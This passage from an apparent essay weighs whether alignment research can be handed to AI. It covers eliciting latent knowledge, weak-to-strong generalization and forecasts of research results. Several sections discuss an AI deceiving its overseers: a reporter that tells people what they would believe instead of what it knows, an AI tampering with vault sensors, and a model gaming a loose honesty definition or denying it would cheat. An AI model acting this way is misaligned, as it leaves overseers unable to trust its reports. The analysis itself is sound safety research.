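Another commenter tried to specify when an ignorant client can succeed. The moon landing was extremely hard to engineer, but anyone could see astronauts land and come home, so President Kennedy, without knowing how to build a rocket, could have offered $500 million to whoever managed it. Such an offer works if the goal is achievable, people can verify success, and the client can describe the goal well enough to offer a reward for it. Louis XV had money and honours to give for a smallpox vaccine, but his century had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. The client in the sketch would probably recognise the drawing she wants, but she cannot describe it.

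This seems the most useful reply, because it turns a general warning into conditions one can check for a particular problem. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that nobody can yet verify a solution to alignment as a whole, but thought people could still outsource the parts they can verify.

The same commenter argued, much as Leike had in 2022, that a lack of reliable verification would stop human researchers too. Wentworth agreed that this was true at any given moment but not over time, because people can verify and outsource more as their understanding grows. When the commenter suggested that people might instead verify an AI's plans for verification, Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring someone to check her plans for checking lines. He thought she would do better to draw some lines herself. His answer implies that researchers who work on a problem for years become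 better clients, while people who only receive the results may not.

The commenter also tested the idea on eliciting latent knowledge, a published problem about how to get an AI to report what it knows. In the problem, an AI guards a vault and might tamper with the vault's sensors. The commenter pasted about eight paragraphs of the description into ChatGPT, asked for solutions, and then asked how a misaligned AI would defeat them. ChatGPT produced several of each, though the commenter admitted that none were new. Another reader thought this illustrated Wentworth's point. The commenter used an early version of ChatGPT, so the quality of its answers is weak evidence about current models. The experiment was possible only because people had already spent a long time writing the eight paragraphs.

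A later reviewer thought Wentworth's essay was not charitable enough, because it hardly engages with the principle that understanding an idea is easier than having it. If that principle were mostly false, the reviewer wrote, anyone who solved alignment could not convince others, and the world does not seem to work that way. One could also train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but the reviewer saw two problems with this. People who know little about alignment cannot test whether the skill of explaining carries over from the training examples to alignment research. And a reckless laboratory may ask its AI for advice and follow the reckless plan it gets back. The reviewer thought the approach might help a cautious laboratory that moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, though nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards.

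The principle helps most once someone has asked a question. A reader can follow every step of an explanation without noticing that it answers the wrong question.

### Mathematics as a test case

In October 2026 OpenAI tried outsourcing open math problems to its model on a very large scale, and posted 722 papers on 372 of them. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it had solutions or progress on roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, with an average computing time of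 about three hours per result.

So people can outsource thinking that they could not do themselves. Wentworth only claimed that trouble is the default, but the scale of this success would be surprising if clients always had to be able to do the work. These clients did have a supply of excellent questions. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of them, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* credits his problems with AI's greatest mathematical successes. In one of them, from 1946, he asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the answer he had conjectured. Erdős had chosen a deep problem and stated it exactly, and mathematics already had a criterion of success, which is a proof.

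OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot see how much guidance the other prompts contained. Some of the questions, however, can be stated briefly. One paper proves that Riemann's zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, a mathematics library that human experts have checked, so there is little room to rig the question.

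Other questions are much harder to write down. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and its users have to write out the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a user might write it as

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

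In Lean the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The mistake eventually comes to light because a false statement has no proof. It would be worse if the user added a condition that no numbers satisfy. The statement would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, the computer would accept a one-line proof, and the user might mistake that for a proof of Fermat's theorem.

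Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. Xena's author considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistaken definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

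For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the author had no reason to expect the remaining statements to be wrong. A buyer who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could still have thought the conjecture itself had been checked.

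It is unclear how far the success carries over to other fields. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system might be a step toward general intelligence, or might owe its success entirely to working in a field where computers can verify answers. Marcus added that OpenAI had published too little to tell which. Either way, the release is weak evidence about a model's ability to choose questions, because OpenAI supplied the problems.

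In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the papers if and when they understand them, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. If alignment researchers left both to AI while bootstrapping, they would have no better idea of what to ask the next model.

### Which alignment problems are stated that well?

Some alignment problems are almost as precisely defined as mathematical ones. A program can measure each of the ten kinds of failure for which Anthropic's Claude found fixes. But these measures, though exact, are proxies for what researchers want. A high score on an honesty benchmark is useful only as evidence that a model is honest, whereas mathematicians wanted the answer to Erdős's unit-distance problem itself.

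Questions about a particular network can also be as exact as a theorem. For example, does a model with random sampling turned off ever produce a certain sentence in response to any of ten thousand listed prompts? A computer can settle this by running them all. But the result doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts, and the list probably leaves out the dangerous situations.

Now take the property that people want. They want a model to report what it knows in every situation it will meet, including those in which nobody can check. Written in the style of a theorem, for a model *M* and a set of situations *S*, this might be

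$$\forall\, s \in S:\quad \text{report}_M(s) = \text{belief}_M(s)$$

The line looks like Fermat's theorem but is much less useful. Anyone can say what *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are, but to define *S*, someone would have to describe situations that do not exist yet, such as a model's first chance to take control of the computers it runs on. Researchers also have no agreed way to determine a network's beliefs from its billions of parameters, or to say which of its internal states count as beliefs.

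A careless definition here can make the claim empty, as in the Lean example. If the asker defines a model's belief as whatever it says under careful questioning, every model is honest under careful questioning by definition. If the asker adds that silence never counts as a false report, a model that refuses every question counts as honest. A person would probably reject both loopholes once somebody pointed them out, but an AI rewarded in training for meeting the definition has an incentive to find others that nobody has pointed out.

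Eliciting latent knowledge is an attempt to pose this question well. It has a concrete setting and a description of what a solution should achieve, and critics evaluate each proposal by looking for a case where it fails. Human judges once assessed proposals in a contest, but there is no automated test, so a proposal that survives every known counterexample may still be wrong.

A model might be able to write the missing definitions, but people would find them hard to check. Axiom's system proved its theorem using a library of AI-written definitions. Mathematicians had already defined every group in textbooks, so a patient person can compare the two. People could compare a definition of honesty for neural networks only with their own sense of what they meant, which is often what they were hoping to clarify. Mathematicians needed generations to arrive at some of their definitions, and they could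 test each candidate on simple cases first. Alignment researchers can also test a definition on small models, but they cannot yet test it on the much more capable models they need it for.

### Letting the model choose the question

A supporter of bootstrapping might reply that people need not do any of this, because a model that can prove theorems may also be able to decide which problem deserves attention. Researchers call this ability taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Laboratories do not yet seem to delegate it to models. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR, an evaluation organisation, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

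Measuring taste requires some record of which choices were good. Four studies from 2026 each used a different source for that record, and each record is only a proxy for what was worth doing.

#### What other researchers cite

Citations are the most plentiful record. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model had to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates, and it scored a point only if it was right with the papers in both orders. Reinforcement learning on these pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which was after the period its training pairs covered.

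The researchers then used this judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of the other ideas it beats. In a group of eight, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7. In evaluations, the trained model's ideas scored higher on potential impact than ideas from untrained models. Nobody has carried out and published those ideas, so the comparison rests on predicted popularity.

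The first result is solid evidence that models can learn what a research community will notice, but it is less clear that this is taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier findings that citation counts reflect an author's visibility, a journal's prestige and social networks more than the quality of research. Far more people also work on capabilities than on alignment, so a method that helps both fields would probably collect more citations than one that only makes models safer. A model trained to seek citations might therefore drift toward capabilities work.

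#### What researchers chose to do next

Trehan and Chopra built 80 questions from the next steps that researchers recommend at the end of their own papers. Each question describes a machine learning project, with its goal and results so far, and offers two directions. The project's researchers recommended one, and the other comes from a similar paper. Eight models answered each question twice, with the options in both orders. A model that guessed at random would choose the researchers' direction both times in 25% of cases. The eight models did so in 45% to 67.5% of cases, and chose the alternative both times in 15% to 36%. In the rest, their answer changed with the order.

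The models' disagreements with the authors were fairly stable. Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompts in four ways, including one that asked the models to predict what the authors would choose, and between 67% and 81% of the disagreements remained on average. The models often chose to scale a method up or apply it more generally where the authors wanted something else. Simply picking the option whose wording was closer to the project's description would have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more than any model did. Ten people also answered some of the questions, in one order only, and 58 of their 95 choices (61%) matched the authors', compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

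Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors as correct, so their figures show what the models prefer, not whether those preferences are right. The models, the strongest of which include GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also predate the mathematical results of October.

Whole research communities provide a broader record. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write over 90,000 research proposals, which the team compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. A language model summarised each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model judged which parts of a human paper had a match among the proposals. Rare matches counted for more. If a fraction *p* of the human papers match another human paper on some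 heading, that heading has the weight

$$w = -\log_2 p$$

Of the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, about 28% shared a problem with a similar 2026 paper and 4% shared an approach. A matching problem had a weight of 1.8 and a matching approach had a weight of 4.6, about two and a half times as much.

People don't often match each other by this measure, scoring 11% to 14% depending on the field. The agents reached about 18% of that human level on ideas and about 26% on the literature they cited. They found the problems much more easily than the approaches. Making the groups of agents up to 17 times larger did little to close the gap.

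A proposal with no human counterpart might be an opportunity that everybody missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers from 2026, without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 0 to 100, reviewers gave the proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71, while the two groups were only four points apart on presentation. Proposals without a human counterpart trailed the papers by 26 points on expected success, and those with one trailed by 15. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without counterparts were mostly weaker ideas.

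That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the human papers. The human researchers had already done the work and could drop ideas that failed. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched more human ideas than any other model but got the worst ratings from reviewers, so agreement with the community is a poor measure of quality. Zhong and colleagues tested mostly small or cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not generalise to the best available models.

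#### What happened when somebody ran the experiments

Kanke tested much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and checked their proposals by running them. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each, estimated the probability of passing and ranked the five. A separate AI agent then tried to carry out every experiment, regardless of rank, with one graphics processor and at most 45 minutes. Three models audited the results.

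The models proposed 415 experiments. The judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, including about three in five of those from the four larger models. Reviewing models also agreed that 73 of the 194 went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Most of the others checked a claim in the paper or took an obvious next step. On one paper, all four larger models proposed the same experiment first, both alone and in teams. Only 5% of all the experiments opened a direction that the paper merely hinted at.

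The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model wrote first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The models tended to write their obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they wrote them, so the top-ranked experiment was also the first one written in 47% of cases. The top-ranked experiment was no more likely than a random one to be sound, valuable and new.

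Models gave all the verdicts, and Kanke had no human researchers to compare them with. The auditors also tended to rank obvious experiments higher, so a model with unusual but excellent taste might have scored badly. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. Still, these are among the strongest public models, and the study's task is closer than the others' to what an automated researcher does.

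None of the four studies is about alignment, where judging proposals may be harder. Kanke cites an August 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in which models judged AI safety research proposals and matched experts' preferences little better than chance. Experts can be wrong too, particularly in a young field whose researchers disagree about its central problems. Experiments have also found that human ideas did not help automated researchers when the target was fixed, but people had chosen that target.

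A laboratory needs little research taste when experiments are cheap. In Kanke's study, proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team, so anyone can run all five and look at the results. That does not work for larger choices, such as which definition of honesty to use in training the next model. Each attempt uses a large share of a laboratory's computing power, and people need some idea of what would count as success before they can learn anything from the result.

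## Getting a model to report what it knows

People could manage with a vaguer idea of success if the model had already learned a good one. A network trained on complaints, thank-you letters, court judgments and advice columns has a lot of evidence about what people want. Perhaps nobody has to define honesty for it, just as a customer does not have to define "clean" for a window cleaner.

This hope combines three claims about a model:

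- it can predict how people would judge an outcome;
- it reports those judgements accurately when someone asks;
- it acts on them, even when nobody is checking.

None of these guarantees the next. A swindler who sells worthless investments to pensioners is very good at predicting what they want and what would alarm them. He might even explain this accurately to a partner, but he would still take the pensioners' money.

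### Knowing what people want and caring about it

An older fear was that people could never describe a goal completely enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, illustrated it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. If the user's mother is inside a burning building and the user asks for her to be farther from its centre, the machine may throw her out of the building. The machine also has a regret button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. That doesn't help much, because a burning beam can kill the user before they reach the button.

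Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made part of this problem easier. Researchers at MIRI had often described how hard it is to write an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. By 2023, GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as that function. He expected the answers to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

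Barnett argued that GPT-4 made its understanding of human values available to anyone who asked, whereas an AI could understand people perfectly and still lie or say nothing. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into its preferences, and that complicated values made this harder because an unreliable procedure then had to instill something more intricate. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had long warned that an AI might know what its makers meant and not care. In the discussion, he asked for concrete ways that good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence.

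One reply compared Barnett's function to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program would be short, but it wouldn't solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the AI and have the same information about the situation. One commenter also suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary text so that people can read how they reach a decision.

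The telephone comparison seems too dismissive, but it points to a real gap. An AI that can consult a good adviser may ignore the advice, or it may search a million plans for the one the adviser rates highest and find one the adviser has badly misjudged. A commenter who sided with MIRI accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, and doubted only that this would survive much stronger optimisation.

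Yudkowsky also thought that the most useful values for a powerful AI, such as willingness to accept correction, were missing from the training text because people do not have them. Someone answered that the text must contain them because people write about these ideas. Both can be right, since the text contains many discussions of a powerful agent that accepts correction but very few examples of one. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a more modest case for optimism, arguing that training on human text probably gives models concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, although a model can have a concept without being motivated by it.

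Bootstrapping depends most directly on the reporting claim. A research assistant that doesn't share its users' values can still help them if its reports are accurate. But reporting is also an action, and a model that doesn't care what its users want may have no reason to report accurately. GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions are weak evidence on this point, because people could judge those answers for themselves.

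### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the vault problem that one of Wentworth's commenters gave to ChatGPT. It concerns reports on questions that people cannot check. The vault holds a diamond, and the AI that protects it works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
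2. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating, and carries it out.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond but leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, and people would rate the video highly. To predict that video, the predictor almost certainly had to work out, somewhere in its computation, that the picture would block the camera's view. In this sense it knows that the diamond is gone, although nothing in its output indicates the theft.

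The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers attach a second output, called the reporter, which can use everything the predictor has worked out to answer them. To train the reporter, they let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is easy to see and people can label every case correctly. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something people cannot follow.

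Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator looks at what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A human simulator looks at the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer. If *z* is the predictor's internal picture of the situation, *v* the video, *a* the actions and *q* a question, the two compute

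$$\text{translator}(q) = T(q, z), \qquad \text{simulator}(q) = H(q, v, a)$$

In every training case people can tell what happened, so *T* and *H* both match the label, and both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters disagree only when people would miss what happened, and developers have no reliable labels for those cases. For example, when the thief leaves the picture behind, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

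More labels of the same kind do not help, because if people label easy cases correctly, both reporters match all the labels, whether there are ten thousand or a million. Mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of the ten thousand cases because they overlooked something, the translator fails to match those 100 labels, while the simulator can match all ten thousand, so training favours the simulator.

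Christiano and colleagues also considered labels from better-informed people, and found a way for each attempt to fail:

- Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. A reporter could still get every label right by imitating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of.
- AI assistants could help people learn more about the world before they label anything. A reporter could imitate these better-educated people, and would still miss tampering that relies on something the predictor has learned and they have not. Teaching people everything the predictor knows might also cost far more computing power than training the predictor did.
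- People could adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. In the worst case that picture contains nothing recognisable as a diamond, and nobody can use it to answer the question.

They therefore looked for ways to make training prefer the translator even when both fit the labels equally well, but concluded that the ones they tried were also insufficient. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea from the contest for such methods. Two situations can produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A simulator that sees only the video must give the same answer in both situations, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change with what is happening. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other hidden difference, without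 reporting whether the diamond is safe.

All this is a worst-case argument, so one counterexample is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues do not show that ordinary training produces the simulator. They found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already has to understand the situation. But developers who see only the training scores cannot tell which reporter they have.

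Christiano gives another example, about translation. Suppose a model has read a great deal of text in both English and a language that its judges cannot read. It may understand both well enough to translate between them. But the judges can tell only whether the English is fluent and plausible, and if they reward that, the model learns to produce it even when the translation is wrong. It might recognise a sentence as sarcastic and translate it as sincere, because the sincere version looks more natural to the judges. A phrasebook of correct translations would let the judges check simple sentences, but many translators that handle "Where is the station?" correctly would differ on a legal contract.

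A reader who depends on a model's analysis of another network is in a similar position to Wentworth's ignorant client. The client may not know what to ask for, whereas this reader knows what to ask but has difficulty trusting the answer.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising a superhuman AI, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a substitute in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as part of OpenAI's Superalignment programme. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

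They first trained the small model on correct answers to some task, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained the large model on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They hoped the large model already understood the task from its original training, so that even flawed labels would be enough to indicate which task to perform.

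Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a fraction:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{fully supervised student} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student trained on its labels answers 75% correctly, and the same student trained on correct labels answers 80% correctly. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the student had only matched its teacher, and −0.1 if the student had scored 58%. PGR is a relative measure, so a student can have a PGR of 0.75 and still get a quarter of the questions wrong, as this one does.

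The large models were from the GPT-4 family, so the experiment is old by the field's standards. The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended heavily on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for alignment because reward models do exactly this task.

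Burns and colleagues found two simple remedies that worked on some tasks. One added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. The other was a small-scale version of bootstrapping that went through two intermediate model sizes. It helped clearly on chess, slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

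The experiment also gives some evidence about the human simulator. A student that perfectly fits its teacher's labels reproduces all the teacher's mistakes and has a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction. When the teacher was much weaker, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment required the correct answers. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

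Later theory broadly agrees. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the teacher's quality and the training objective. It advises against training too long on weak labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student in some problems beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Without those assumptions, the student could disagree with its teacher simply because the student is wrong.

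The experiment resembles the real problem in one important way, in that the supervisor makes mistakes the student can avoid. Burns and colleagues point out that it is probably too easy in two ways. First, a large model has no particular reason to have learned how a small model gets things wrong, whereas a model trained on human writing has seen a great many human errors and could readily imitate them. Second, the large model's training text already included people discussing or performing most of the test tasks. A superhuman model may have worked out things that no text states, and these could be harder to elicit.

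Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, both to train the fully supervised student and to grade all the tests. The experimenters had these answers and withheld them from the weakly supervised student. AI agents have since raised the PGR to 0.97, close to the maximum, in an experiment of this kind. But when people supervise a model on questions that nobody can answer, they will not be able to tell whether they have recovered 97% of the gap or 10%.

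### Labels from the model itself

One way to avoid a weak teacher's mistakes is to remove the teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Burns, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, let pretrained models label their own training examples. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together.

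Consider four claims: 5 + 3 = 8, 5 + 3 = 9, 12 − 4 = 8 and 12 − 4 = 7. If the first three carry the labels true, false and true, a model that knows arithmetic will confidently predict "false" for the last. With the labels false, true and true, it has no clear pattern to continue. The score therefore rewards labels that the model can predict from all the others. Calling every claim true would also be easy to predict, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both counting as true. For a set *D* of examples *x* with labels *y*, the total is

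$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where *P* is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after seeing the other labelled examples, *I* counts the contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two.

There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps the label if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the label, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it escape from a bad start. It can also return to earlier examples and relabel them. Developers then train the model on the finished set.

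Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on correct labels, using Llama 3 models. ICM did as well at checking answers to school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It beat training on labels from paid human annotators at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. The researchers at first suspected that they had trained on the correct labels by accident. They reran the experiments with those labels removed from the file, and one researcher reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

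They also tested ICM on deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models are much better than people. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. The model trained with ICM reached 80%, the same as a model trained on correct labels, while a model trained on the annotators' labels did worse. This is close to what bootstrapping needs, since the model used knowledge that its human supervisors lacked. However, the researchers could check the result because the bloggers had stated their gender.

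Another experiment shows that ICM can draw out a concept the model already has but can't work out what a particular person means by a word. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better, with the correct answer always being the one that mentioned the sun. ICM was no more accurate than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun.

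*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both results. Methods of this kind use no labels, yet they have matched training on correct ones. According to the theory, the information comes from the pretrained model, because searching for coherent labels amounts to searching for the labelling that is simplest to describe using that model. The paper proves that, within a class of methods that favour simple descriptions, this one maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The search will tend to find the truth if truth is a simple concept for the model, but it will miss a sun-lover's taste if that taste is not.

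Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with what Anthropic already rewards, not whether the assistant is honest about matters that this reward model would misjudge.

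The method has no general defence against the human simulator either. If a model labels every claim according to what an educated reader would believe, the labels score well because they are easy to predict from one another and rarely contradict one another. On TruthfulQA, the search nonetheless found the truth where many people hold a misconception, which is evidence that truth can be the more natural concept for a model. But people have corrected those misconceptions in print many times, which they haven't done for questions that no human has answered.

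The tests also concern facts outside the model, such as the answer to a sum or who wrote a blog post. Alignment researchers want to know about the model itself, for instance whether it would falsify an experiment if it expected not to be caught. Consistency is little help with such a question, because a model that would cheat in many situations and denies it for each one is giving consistent answers.

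## Forecasting which alignment methods will work

People can test whether a model would falsify an experiment by observing its behavior, since asking it is not enough. Another model can try to forecast the test result beforehand.

Good forecasts would save computing power. If a laboratory has a hundred ideas for making a model more honest but only enough computing power to test five, a forecaster that ranks ideas even moderately well will choose a better five than a random draw would. Nearly all the research on such forecasts is about predicting accuracy or efficiency scores in ordinary machine learning. The main exception, from September 2026, forecasts alignment failures.

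### Learning from published comparisons

A paper that introduces a method usually compares it with older ones on the same benchmarks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns these comparisons into questions. Each question states a research goal, describes two methods and names the benchmarks. For example, it might describe two jailbreaking techniques and ask which one succeeds more often. The correct answer is the method that won on more of the benchmarks.

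A language model extracted the methods and results from conference papers, with instructions to keep the results out of the descriptions. The researchers compared methods only within a single paper, because settings may differ between papers. They also dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test questions against the papers. The most common mistake was reading a score the wrong way round. For example, a high attack success rate means the method works well in a paper about attacks, but badly in a paper about defences. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

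A fair test also requires that the forecaster has not already seen the results. Wen and colleagues started from GPT-4.1, whose training data ended on June 1, 2024. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 pairs of earlier methods and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after that date. The system could look up related papers, but only older ones.

The fine-tuned system answered 77% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and close to 50% for other leading models of the time. Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models' scores as no better than guessing, but like Tong and colleagues, they counted an answer only if it was right with the options in both orders. Under that rule, guessing separately for each order would score 25% on average, while guessing once and keeping the same answer would score 50%. The untuned models may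 therefore have done slightly better than chance. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, probably because it was trained on its own reasoning, which was often unsound.

The researchers also gave 45 of the questions to 25 experts on language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 questions (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, gave a combined score of 27. The system beat the vote by only seven questions and the best experts by two, so the comparison is better evidence that people find this task hard than that the system is much better at it. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each question.

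The system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the new one had, so it was not simply picking the new method, which papers usually report as the winner. Adding the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing methods did not mislead it either. A harder test used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, spending an average of 103 hours on each one. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak.

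In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Each question concerned one leaderboard, so a method could win on one and lose on another. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20% to 77.1% under the same strict scoring. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

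The main test was easier than Wen and colleagues' in one respect, because its training and test pairs came from the same years. The small model could therefore learn from papers that appeared after the ones it was predicting. On 705 pairs from 2024 or later, in fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, most trained versions of the small model scored between 46% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are well above the 25% expected from coin tosses, but the small model had lost most of its advantage over GPT-5. On Wen and colleagues' own test questions, the small model's best version scored 67.5%.

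The best version had learned through reinforcement learning to give reasons before its answer, but the reasons grew shorter and more superficial as training went on. It sometimes preferred a method for being "more recent" even though the descriptions contained no dates. A lab might still find its rankings useful but would learn little from its explanations.

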